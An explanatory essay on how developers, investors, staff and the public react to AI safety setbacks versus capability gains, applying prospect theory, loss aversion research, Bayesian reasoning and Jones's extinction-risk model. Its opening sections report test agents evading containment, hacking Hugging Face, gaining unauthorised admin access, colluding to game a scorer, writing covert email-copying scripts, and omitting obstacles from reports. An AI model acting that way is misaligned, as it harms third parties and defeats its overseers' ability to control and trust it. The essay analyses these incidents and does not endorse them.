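# How stakeholders weigh AI safety setbacks against capability gains

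## What counts as a setback, a gain and an asymmetric response

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and a few others. Every few months one of them releases a more capable model. In 2026 several of them have also had to admit that a model did something nobody had authorised. Developers, investors, staff and the public react to both kinds of news. Researchers in psychology and finance have long suspected that people react more strongly to bad news.

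A *safety setback* is an event or finding that shows that an AI system or a developer's safeguards are less safe than people believed or the developer promised. A *capability gain* is a new model or result that shows AI systems can do more than they could before. An *asymmetric response* is a reaction to a setback that differs in size, duration or kind from the reaction to a gain of comparable size. The main difficulty is judging whether a setback and a gain are comparable in size.

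### A setback, a gain, and a model that was both

The best-documented setback of 2026 happened at OpenAI in July. The company was running an internal test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) attack practice software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other. They got round both limits, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's summary of its technical report. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share open-source models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring picked up odd activity on its own network on 19 July, staff connected it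 to Hugging Face the next day, and the company admitted its part on 21 July. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, studied about 1,300 agent transcripts without taking payment. Some 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack, reports Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The commonest reason in the agents' written reasoning was to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so as to fool it. (OpenAI's scorer did not in fact make the check the agents were worried about, so the whole effort earned them nothing.)

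The outside review by METR and Redwood covered only 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes, and the agreement excluded the quality of the safeguards and the extent of the damage. In its technical report, OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. METR and Redwood did not check that claim, and readers who believe it will think the setback smaller.

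An event can be a safety setback even if it harms no one. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This was a setback because OpenAI learned that its agent was less reliable than it had thought.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of a capability gain. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing the model in phases on 3 September and claimed that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes a more concrete claim, that Astra can work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, so developers need not build a special connection to each one. All of these claims came from OpenAI's launch material,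 and the size of the gain was at that point largely the company's own estimate.

Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the same model had met the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework (a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards or pauses). Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. This is a gain for a firm that wants to find the holes in its own software before criminals do, but a setback for anyone who had assumed that such attacks still needed skilled people. Further facts about Astra will not settle which description is right.

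A single release can also combine a setback and a gain. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The intermediate version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was never released because, the company said, it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, 2026). In an internal test on recent browser flaws, the new model ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*, 2026). It also failed more often to mention obstacles when reporting on its work, and in early tests it was less resistant to people trying to get round its rules. OpenAI then tightened the default restrictions so far that the new model is less useful than the old one for permitted security work. Anyone interpreting a poll or share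 price from that week has to decide which of these things people were reacting to.

### What reaches the public, and when

Many harms involving AI are not setbacks in this sense. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, added 148 entries from May to July 2026. The largest group (27) concerned scams and impersonation, and only 11 concerned agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Voice-cloning scams do real damage, but they seldom show that a model is less safe than people thought. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that the totals don't measure how often harm occurs, since they partly reflect what the editors happened to research.

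Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, lists 59 publicly reported cases, from July 2025 to September 2026, of agents taking harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them. The length of the delay depends heavily on when one starts counting. OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face intrusion ten days after it began, but 70 days after 12 May, when an agent left the first unauthorised note.

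People outside a company can react to a setback only once it is disclosed, and disclosures come in batches. OpenAI published six more incidents in September, its first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It disclosed four others in October and rated two of them "critical", although it had found or disclosed them only months after they occurred (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Manifold found that fewer than a quarter of disclosures gave the root cause in full. Developers, by contrast, choose when to announce a gain and have demonstrations ready. If people respond faster to gains, this preparation may be part of the reason.

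The table lists the events of 2026 that matter most for the evidence. One is Anthropic's disclosure of two incidents involving its own models, which came within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Two entries are neither setbacks nor gains. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). On 19 November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, and Amodei promised that it would not bend to business pressure on safety, according to *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times).

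| Date (2026) | Event | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents under test break into Hugging Face | Setback | OpenAI |
| Late July | Anthropic reports two incidents, one during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute | Setback | Nolan |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity | Both | OpenAI |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra | Gain | Ruberry |
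| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Call to slow down | Moran |
| Mid-September | OpenAI discloses six more agent incidents | Setback | Forlini |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Setback, with response | Ray |
| Mid-October | OpenAI discloses four more incidents, two of them "critical" | Setback | Forlini |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Both | Bloomberg |
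| 18 November | OpenAI discloses the unused email-copying scripts | Setback | Hindustan Times |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading | Stock market listing | Hindustan Times |

### Who stands to gain or lose

Developers depend on capability gains for revenue. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, against $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, by Moran's account. Setbacks cost developers money too, even when they happen at other companies. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation down on its business, even if its own models were not at fault. So rivals share the cost of one company's accident, while a company that slows down alone bears the whole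 cost of doing so. Anthropic seems to see it this way. As the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads its position in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get its models to improve their successors.

Investors share in the gains, and the most they can lose is their stake. But the value of an AI company depends on the continued spread of a technology that its own makers say could do worldwide harm, as CBS News points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Caution can also cost investors money. If OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot, analysts may judge Anthropic to be slow, according to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. Investors would then be treating a missed gain as a loss.

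Staff at AI companies who hold shares or options gain financially from each advance, but they also see failures before outsiders do and may feel responsible for them. More than 1,100 employees of four companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary.

The public stands to get the medical advances and higher productivity that developers promise, but also to suffer the accidents. Most people have no shares to sell and no say in what a developer releases. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks for everyone else. This is slightly unfair, since the filing's legal purpose is to warn investors. He makes a better point when he asks for a similar document for the public, which has none.

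### Four senses of asymmetry

Most people who say that bad news counts for more mean the *size* of the reaction. For example, trust in a company might fall eight points after a failure and rise two after a success. But a large reaction can disappear within a week, so *duration* has to be measured separately. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 fifty days after it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It is hard to say whether that is a long time, because nobody knows what the matching interval after a gain would be.

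Reactions to setbacks and gains also differ in kind. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI locked away the main model involved, delayed its large training runs and let outside investigators in, whereas a successful launch leads customers to subscribe and competitors to hurry. Subscriptions and investigations can't be measured on the same scale, and a study that tracks only sales will miss most of the reaction to a setback.

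Responses can also be asymmetric in the *amount of evidence* people need before they act, which is the easiest sense to overlook. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed the agents' message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. The company missed or failed to act on several such warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July its security staff dealt with an outage that the agents had caused, and the tests resumed. OpenAI may have demanded far more proof of danger than it would have demanded of progress. But it says the people who led the July response did not know what the message board was or why it mattered, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish such ignorance from a decision to ignore a known danger. OpenAI acted on less evidence with Astra, warning before it had finished testing that the model *might* reach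 the Critical level.

### The missing unit

For size, at least, the idea fits in one line:

asymmetry = response to a loss ÷ response to an equal gain

A value of 1 means that people treat the two alike, and anything above 1 means that the loss counts for more. Money makes this easy, since losing $100 and finding $100 are equal by construction, and psychologists measure loss aversion (the weighting of losses above equal gains) in just this way. A breach and a record score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, have no such unit in common. What an observer actually sees, if responses grow in proportion to events, is a product:

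observed ratio = (sensitivity to losses ÷ sensitivity to gains) × (size of the loss ÷ size of the gain)

A response is asymmetric if people are more sensitive to one kind of news than the other, after allowing for how much each event matters. Suppose a company's shares fall 6% after a breach and rise 2% after a launch. Investors may have been three times as sensitive to bad news, or they may have been even-handed and the breach mattered three times as much to future profits. The share prices alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Expectations also complicate the comparison, because people react to the part of the news that surprises them. Franzen opened his report on Astra's launch by confirming the rumours about it, so some of the reaction had presumably happened already.

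One way around this is to ask people how many months of delay they would accept to halve the risk of a serious breach. Their answers give an exchange rate between delay and safety, which defines when a setback and a gain are equal. Amodei offered such a trade in his essay when he argued that a year or two of slower progress, spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. To find an asymmetry, a researcher has to ask both what people would give up for more safety and what they would want in return for less. A weakness of this method is that respondents don't have to live with the delay they accept.

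An experimenter can instead randomly assign some participants to read about a failure and others to read about an advance. Any difference in their answers then comes from the text or from luck, and a large sample keeps the effect of luck small. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented AI systems or policies whose features vary at random, which lets the researcher estimate the effect of each feature. This works well for one feature that moves up or down from a stated level, such as the share of dangerous requests a model blocks rising from 90% to 95% or falling to 85%. But it doesn't make five points of blocking equal to five points on a mathematics test, because the experimenter chose both numbers.

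The remaining approach is to follow one outcome, such as a trust score or a share price, through good news and bad. This measures the responses in a common unit, but the events themselves are still not comparable. Prices are also noisy. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, sold at $83, opened at $111.50 on their first day, up 34%, and closed just over $97, up 17%, while US indexes hit seven-month lows. An event study tries to remove such market movements and keep the abnormal return, the part of a share's return that they do not explain. This is difficult for the main events of 2026 because Anthropic had no public share price until 19 November and OpenAI has postponed its own listing until next year. When the Hugging Face news broke, investors who wanted to react on the stock market had to trade other companies' shares.

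## Reference points and loss aversion as explanations

Loss aversion is the usual explanation for why people might react more strongly to a breach than to a launch. It comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles. The theory is best known for the phrase "losses loom larger than gains". But an outcome is a loss only relative to a reference point, and the reference point people use for AI may explain more of their reactions than loss aversion does.

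### The theory and its numbers

In prospect theory, people care about changes from a reference point, whereas older theories of choice assumed that they care about where they end up, such as how rich they will be. An employee who expected a bonus of $5,000 and gets $3,000 is richer than before but still disappointed. A change also matters less the further it is from the reference point, so the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $1,010 to $1,020. Finally, people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion.

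Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put these ideas into a formula:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

Here x is the distance from the reference point. If the exponent α is below 1, sensitivity falls with distance, and λ is the weight on losses relative to gains of the same size. Their median estimates were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, so a loss of $100 weighs 2.25 times as much as a gain of $100.

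These numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles on a computer. In the questions most relevant to loss aversion, the students faced an even chance of losing a fixed sum or winning a larger one, and the experimenters varied the prize until the gamble became acceptable. The median student wanted a possible win of $202 to risk losing $100, and $61 to risk losing $25. No one actually lost money, because each student received a flat $25. Tversky and Kahneman defended this by arguing that people paid according to their choices had behaved much the same in other experiments.

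People tend to forget the half of the theory that concerns probabilities. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to losing $14 for certain, and a 1% chance of winning $400 as equivalent to gaining $12, although the average loss or gain is only $4. So people give remote possibilities too much weight in both directions, which could inflate both the fear of an AI catastrophe and the hope of a miracle cure. But Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether, so the theory makes no firm prediction about the rarest outcomes, such as the worst AI scenarios.

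### A release that is better on balance

Suppose that capability and safety could be scored on a common scale, where a point of one matters exactly as much as a point of the other. (No such scale exists.) A new model scores 10 points higher than its predecessor on capability and 5 points lower on safety. It is 5 points better overall. If people value the two changes separately and add up the results, the 1992 estimates give:

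10^0.88 − 2.25 × 5^0.88 = 7.59 − 9.27 = −1.69

The improvement counts as a net loss. With no loss aversion (λ = 1), the same release is worth +3.46. (All figures are rounded only at the end.)

The release's value depends on what people expected. If everyone already knew that safety would drop by 5 points, the drop is part of the reference point and does not count as a loss, so the release is worth +7.59. If people had instead expected capability to rise by 12 points, a gain of 10 falls 2 points short, so even the capability result counts as a loss.

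| What people expected | Capability, relative to expectation | Safety, relative to expectation | Value if λ = 2.25 | Value if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +10 | −5 | −1.69 | +3.46 |
| Safety down 5 | +10 | 0 | +7.59 | +7.59 |
| Capability up 12 | −2 | −5 | −13.42 | −5.96 |
| Capability up 12, safety down 5 | −2 | 0 | −4.14 | −1.84 |

The model is the same in every row. Raising λ from 1 to 2.25 lowers the value in the first row by about 5 points, while changing the expectations moves it by as much as 21, so the reference point can matter more than λ. A hostile reaction to a release is therefore weak evidence of loss aversion, because an observer with λ = 1 who had expected more would also be unhappy.

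The example also assumes that people evaluate capability and safety separately. Someone who nets them first sees a gain of 5 points, which is worth +4.12 for any λ, because λ only multiplies losses. People are probably more likely to net the two if they hear about both in one launch announcement than if the incident comes a month after the launch.

Timing matters for bad news alone as well. If each of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed together in September had been worth −5 points, the formula would put the damage at −44.9 for the batch, but at −55.6 for six separate disclosures, assuming that people started afresh each time. A company that wanted to limit the reaction would save up its bad news. (This is arithmetic and no evidence of anyone's motives.)

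### What people compare an AI system with

Prospect theory doesn't predict which reference point people will use. Tversky and Kahneman describe a framing phase, in which people form a picture of the options before valuing them, but concede that "no formal theory of framing is available". Anyone who applies the theory to AI has to find the reference point some other way, and there are at least four candidates.

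The simplest reference point is today's systems. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, customers kept the model they already had, so by this standard they lost nothing. Someone who judged by the expected pace of progress would see a loss, since the next model was late. A third standard could be what the developer promised. A company that holds back an unsafe model after promising to do so has only kept its word. People may also borrow a standard from another industry, most often aviation, where passengers assume the manufacturer finds the faults before they board. By that standard, it is reassuring that the model was not released, though perhaps alarming that it came so close.

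Whether this decision was bad news depends on which of the four reference points is used, and people may well use different ones. Customers can compare a new model with the one they used yesterday, while investors have paid a price that already includes a forecast. Most of the public have no forecast and know little about the previous version, so they can more easily use a promise or a comparison with aircraft.

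Developers set reference points for themselves when they make promises, and these can later work against them. Dario Amodei's vow not to compromise on safety probably reassured some people, but any later compromise will count as a loss, even if Anthropic's safeguards remain better than its competitors'. If people judge companies mainly by their promises, the theory implies that a more ambitious safety policy puts a company's reputation at greater risk, because the company can fall further short of it.

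The aviation standard is harsh on AI for a different reason. Airlines and regulators have spent decades investigating accidents and correcting their causes, and they can calculate accident rates because they know how many flights take off each year. Manifold Security's 59 cases of agents taking harmful actions look terrible beside that record, but nobody can turn them into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents carried out over the same period.

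### How reference points move

People tend to expect more progress as models improve. If each new model is 10 points better than the last, they will come to expect 10 points, and a gain of exactly 10 will be worth zero to them. Rumours raise expectations further before a launch, whereas people had no warning of the break-in at Hugging Face. People could therefore look loss averse when they aren't. With λ = 1, an expected gain of 10 points scores 0 and an unexpected setback of 5 points scores −4.12.

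Falling short of expectations can also change how much risk people take. Tversky and Kahneman found that the median student valued a coin flip for $100 or nothing at only $36, less than its average payout of $50. With losses, the median student preferred to gamble. A coin flip to lose $100 or nothing was as bad as a certain loss of $42, and so better than losing $50 for sure. By analogy, a developer that expected to lead and finds itself behind should be tempted to gamble on catching up, for example by cutting short its tests. Loss aversion doesn't affect this prediction, because its coefficient λ multiplies both options and cancels out. However, companies are restrained by boards, lawyers and regulators, and may not behave as individual students do.

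The reference point for safety can fall. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one way this happens the *normalisation of deviance*, in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had found on earlier flights that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. The shuttle came home safely each time, and engineers and managers gradually redefined the damage as an acceptable risk. A seal then failed on the cold morning of Challenger's last launch. In Vaughan's account, their idea of normal had shifted slightly with every flight, and they hadn't knowingly broken the rules.

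In the worked example's terms, a fault that used to score −5 came to score 0, though it was just as dangerous as before. The same could happen with AI agents. After OpenAI's disclosures in September, October and November, a reader may regard another disobedient agent as normal, particularly if it did no lasting damage. The effect would be more dangerous inside a company, because staff who no longer see a fault as a problem have no reason to stop a test.

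Normalisation requires people to know about a deviation and get used to it. If the people in charge did not understand the agents' message board, as OpenAI says, the company's slow response was a failure of communication, not normalisation. A company can fix poor communication by passing warnings on, but this does not work once people have normalised a fault, because they will pass it on as routine.

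### How many people are loss averse

So far we have assumed that λ is above 1. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asserted that most people dislike a coin flip in which they could win or lose the same amount, and economists later used loss aversion to explain phenomena as varied as share returns and opposition to free trade. But most of the direct evidence came from university students.

*Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) tested loss aversion in three representative US surveys, with 3,000 participants in all and real rewards. About half of the participants were *loss tolerant*, meaning they would accept gambles in which they stood to lose more than they could win. Earlier studies and expert predictions had put the loss-averse share at 70 to 90%.

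In the question that shows the result most clearly, participants chose between nothing and a coin flip that would win them $10 or lose them $12. The flip loses a dollar on average, so anyone even slightly loss averse should refuse it. In the representative sample, 60% accepted the flip, compared with 28% in a student sample. Chapman and colleagues asked economists to predict these figures. The economists predicted 31% for the students, which was close, but only 30% for the public. Only 10% of the economists would have taken the bet themselves.

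One question can't separate loss aversion from a general taste for risk, so the researchers also estimated λ for each person. A computer asked 20 questions, choosing each based on earlier answers. It initially assumed that people were strongly loss averse (λ = 2.3), which, if anything, should have biased the results against loss tolerance. The estimated λ was below 1 for 57% of people. With a shorter series of 10 questions, the figure was 47% for the same 1,000 people, so the share should be reported only as "about half".

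Chapman and colleagues gave participants a stock of points at the start and took losses out of it, but carelessness with newly received money does not seem to explain the results. It should also have shown up when the same people could only win, yet they were cautious then. Just 39% preferred a coin flip for $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90. The sums were still small, however, and researchers cannot expose a representative sample to a real risk of losing its savings.

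Individual attitudes were only moderately stable. Of the people who were loss tolerant in one survey, 71% were loss tolerant again about six months later. Loss aversion was more common among people with more education and higher scores on a reasoning test. Researchers at AI companies could therefore be more loss averse than the public, though the results don't show that any participants worked on AI.

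Chapman and colleagues also found more loss tolerance among people who had recently suffered a financial shock, and suggest that people may get used to losing. They acknowledge that loss-tolerant people may instead run into more losses. *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* (2026) suggests the opposite effect. In interviews with owners and managers in a competitive industry, 74% had a λ above 1 and 30% had one above 3, and both figures rose with experience of the market. This could be partly because reckless owners go bankrupt before they become experienced. Still, the finding means one can't assume that a series of AI incidents will dull people's reactions.

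### The dispute among psychologists

Researchers were disputing loss aversion before these results. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, contend that social scientists kept believing in it despite contrary evidence, and use the sociology of science to explain why. They would prefer researchers to ask when losses weigh more than gains and when they don't. In *The case against loss aversion*, Collins discusses the psychologist Eldad Yechiam's critique of how the 1979 paper came to assume loss aversion.

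Defenders of loss aversion accepted some of the criticism. In *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, Simonson and Kivetz (2018) reject some of Gal and Rucker's evidence and call their conclusion overstated, but consider the overall message worthwhile. By calling loss aversion "contingent" in their title, they concede that it depends on circumstances.

Loss aversion may depend on the size of the stakes. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, records mixed results from one attempt to repeat a 2020 defence of loss aversion. The original findings held up under the original method, but Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for small amounts when they presented equal ranges of gains and losses in random order to 2,001 people. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon's *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reaches the opposite conclusion,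 comparing small stakes with stakes 200 times as large using a method that makes no assumptions about the shape of the value curve.

Equal ranges matter because people judge an amount partly by the other amounts on offer. If an experimenter offers gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, a $20 loss is the largest loss offered, while a $20 gain is about the middle of the gains. The participant may look loss averse only because of the ranges offered. News about AI could produce the same effect. Someone who reads about large advances every week and about a serious breach twice a year will rank the breach as extreme.

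Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% chance that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this with two smaller meta-analyses that found lower values. The table applies each estimate to the release in the worked example, with no change expected and α held at 0.88.

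| Evidence | λ | Value of the release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 graduate students (Tversky and Kahneman) | 2.25 | −1.69 |
| 150 articles from many fields (Brown and colleagues) | 1.955 | −0.47 |
| 33 studies of consumers choosing brands (Healthcare Economist) | 1.49 to 1.73 | +1.44 to +0.45 |
| 17 studies of gambles (Healthcare Economist) | 1.31 | +2.19 |

The value changes sign at λ = 1.84, within the range that Brown and colleagues consider plausible. So even if one accepts the largest meta-analysis, the theory can't predict whether people would welcome this release.

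The large meta-analysis and the American surveys, which share an author in the economist Colin Camerer, contradict each other less than they seem to. Chapman and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to earlier research's reliance on students and partly to its methods. Some studies never offered a gamble that was unfavourable on average, so loss-tolerant participants could not show their tolerance. The team also thinks its results support the basic idea of prospect theory, because nearly everyone treated gains and losses differently, though many people gave more weight to gains.

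### From gambles to a technology

Even a settled value of λ for money might be useless for predicting how people feel about AI. Most participants in the American surveys showed the endowment effect, meaning they demanded more to give up a thing than they would have paid to get it. Chapman and colleagues found no correlation between a person's endowment effect and any of their measures of loss aversion over gambles, although textbooks usually explain the effect by loss aversion. Loss aversion was related to financial shocks, such as losing a job, but not to personal ones, such as divorce. If attitudes to losing $12 don't predict how the same person feels about giving up a possession, they are unlikely to predict how that person feels about a less reliable chatbot.

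Loss aversion depends on the situation as well as the person. *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* includes thousands of staffing decisions at a retail chain, in which managers were strongly loss averse on slow days and not at all on busy ones. Launch week at an AI company is presumably more like a busy day, so decision-makers there may be less loss averse that week.

The studies of brand choice are probably the closest match, because customers there weigh features of real products. The λ of 1.49 to 1.73 from those studies might be a fair first guess for a customer choosing between two models. It would be a worse guess for a citizen with no subscription, who may bear the harm of an accident while someone else collects the profit. Unlike in a gamble, the loser and the winner would then be different people, and a strong reaction may come from a sense of unfairness, which λ was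 never meant to measure.

A gamble also has known odds, so losing one coin flip reveals nothing about the next, whereas a safety setback gives people new information about risk. When agents escape from a test that was supposed to contain them, people learn that other tests may also fail to contain agents, and they may lower their trust in the developer by more than a success would raise it. An observer with no loss aversion (λ = 1) could therefore have good reason to react just as strongly.

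## When it is rational to give setbacks more weight

There are three good reasons to react more strongly to a breach than to a launch: failures provide information, some harm is permanent, and extra wealth adds less to people's welfare the richer they already are. These reasons apply to society as a whole, but the companies that decide on releases have their own incentives.

### What a failure reveals

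Suppose an observer sees a 10% chance that a developer's containment (the barriers that keep agents inside a test) is flawed. If it is sound, agents escape from one test in 100. If it is flawed, they escape from one in five. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives:

chance of a flaw after an escape = (0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 69%

chance of a flaw after a clean test = (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 8%

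One escape raises the observer's estimate by 59 percentage points, while one clean test lowers it by less than 2. The developer would need about 14 clean tests in a row to bring it back to 10%. A pollster tracking the observer's trust would find a large asymmetry, even though the observer is unbiased.

The escape is informative because it is rare. A success would be just as informative if a developer's systems nearly always failed. Reactions should therefore shrink as incidents accumulate. A second escape would raise the observer's estimate from 69% to 98%, which is half the size of the first increase. So a muted response to a company's sixth incident may mean that people had already concluded the safeguards are poor, not that they have come to see such incidents as normal.

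A clean result reveals little here because a flawed system passes four tests out of five. Real tests have a similar weakness. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models tests as estimating a lower bound on what an AI system can do, so a clean result may only mean that the testers failed to bring out a dangerous capability. Harder tests would reduce the asymmetry. If a flawed system failed 95% of the time, a single clean result would cut the observer's estimate from 10% to under 1%.

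### Harm that cannot be undone

The risk of permanent harm gives people a reason to delay a release even when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Suppose a release has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it brings 10 points of benefit a year for ten years, and if it is unsafe, it does 200 points of permanent harm. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 points on average. But if a year of testing would show whether it is safe, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 points on average, because society loses one year of benefit but avoids the harm.

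If the developer could withdraw an unsafe model after only 20 points of harm, releasing at once would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, which beats waiting. The case for delay therefore depends on whether anyone can reverse the mistake. Because a developer can release a delayed model later but can't always undo a release, a warning sign may justify a pause even though equally striking good news would not justify hurrying.

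Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In its illustrative scenario, a developer that put all its computing power into safety research would need at least 17 months to make the most advanced model safe enough to meet an assumed limit on monthly risk. If the research were half as productive, that minimum would double to 34 months.

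### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones combines the permanence of extinction with the declining value of extra wealth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that society runs advanced AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and each year carries an extinction risk δ, so the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). Society chooses T to maximise

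e^(−δT) × u(c)

where u(c) is the welfare a person gets from consuming c, and death counts as zero. To keep the sums simple, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume c for ever.

Running the AI for one more year costs a chance δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the two are equal:

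δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), or u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ

The left side of the second equation, v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

The answer then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under *log utility*, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and v rises by gT over the T years. If v now stands for today's value, the stopping rule becomes v + gT = g/δ, and so

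T* = 1/δ − v/g

With g = 10%, δ = 1% and v = 6, the formula gives 100 − 60 = 40 years. Consumption grows about 55-fold (e⁴), and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. Jones doesn't recommend this gamble. He calls his values for δ "completely made up", and the result is very sensitive to them. At a yearly risk of 1.5% the formula gives less than seven years, and above 1.67% it implies that society should never start.

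Welfare may level off faster than log utility implies, for example with a curvature coefficient of 2 instead of 1. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, the welfare function that matches v = 6 is then u(c) = 7 − 1/c. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Society stops after 4.5 years, having run a 4% risk.

| Curvature | Yearly extinction risk | Years of AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
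|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 1% | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 1 (log utility) | 1.5% | 6.7 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The function 7 − 1/c also explains the asymmetry. Welfare today is 6. Infinite wealth would raise it to 7, and extinction would reduce it to 0. The loss from extinction is therefore six times the largest possible gain from wealth, even though the model includes no loss aversion and no reference point other than death.

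People with different incomes should also accept different levels of risk. For growth of 10%, someone with average consumption and a coefficient of 2 would accept a yearly risk of up to 1.67%. Someone who consumes half as much would accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much would accept up to 0.8%. By this reasoning, the wealthy founders of AI companies should be among the most cautious people, unless they have an unusual taste for risk.

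### When AI also lengthens lives

In a second version of the model, society faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts AI, and growth rises from 2% a year to 10%. With a coefficient of 2, Jones finds that society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI instead delivered infinite consumption immediately, the limit would rise only to 7.1%.

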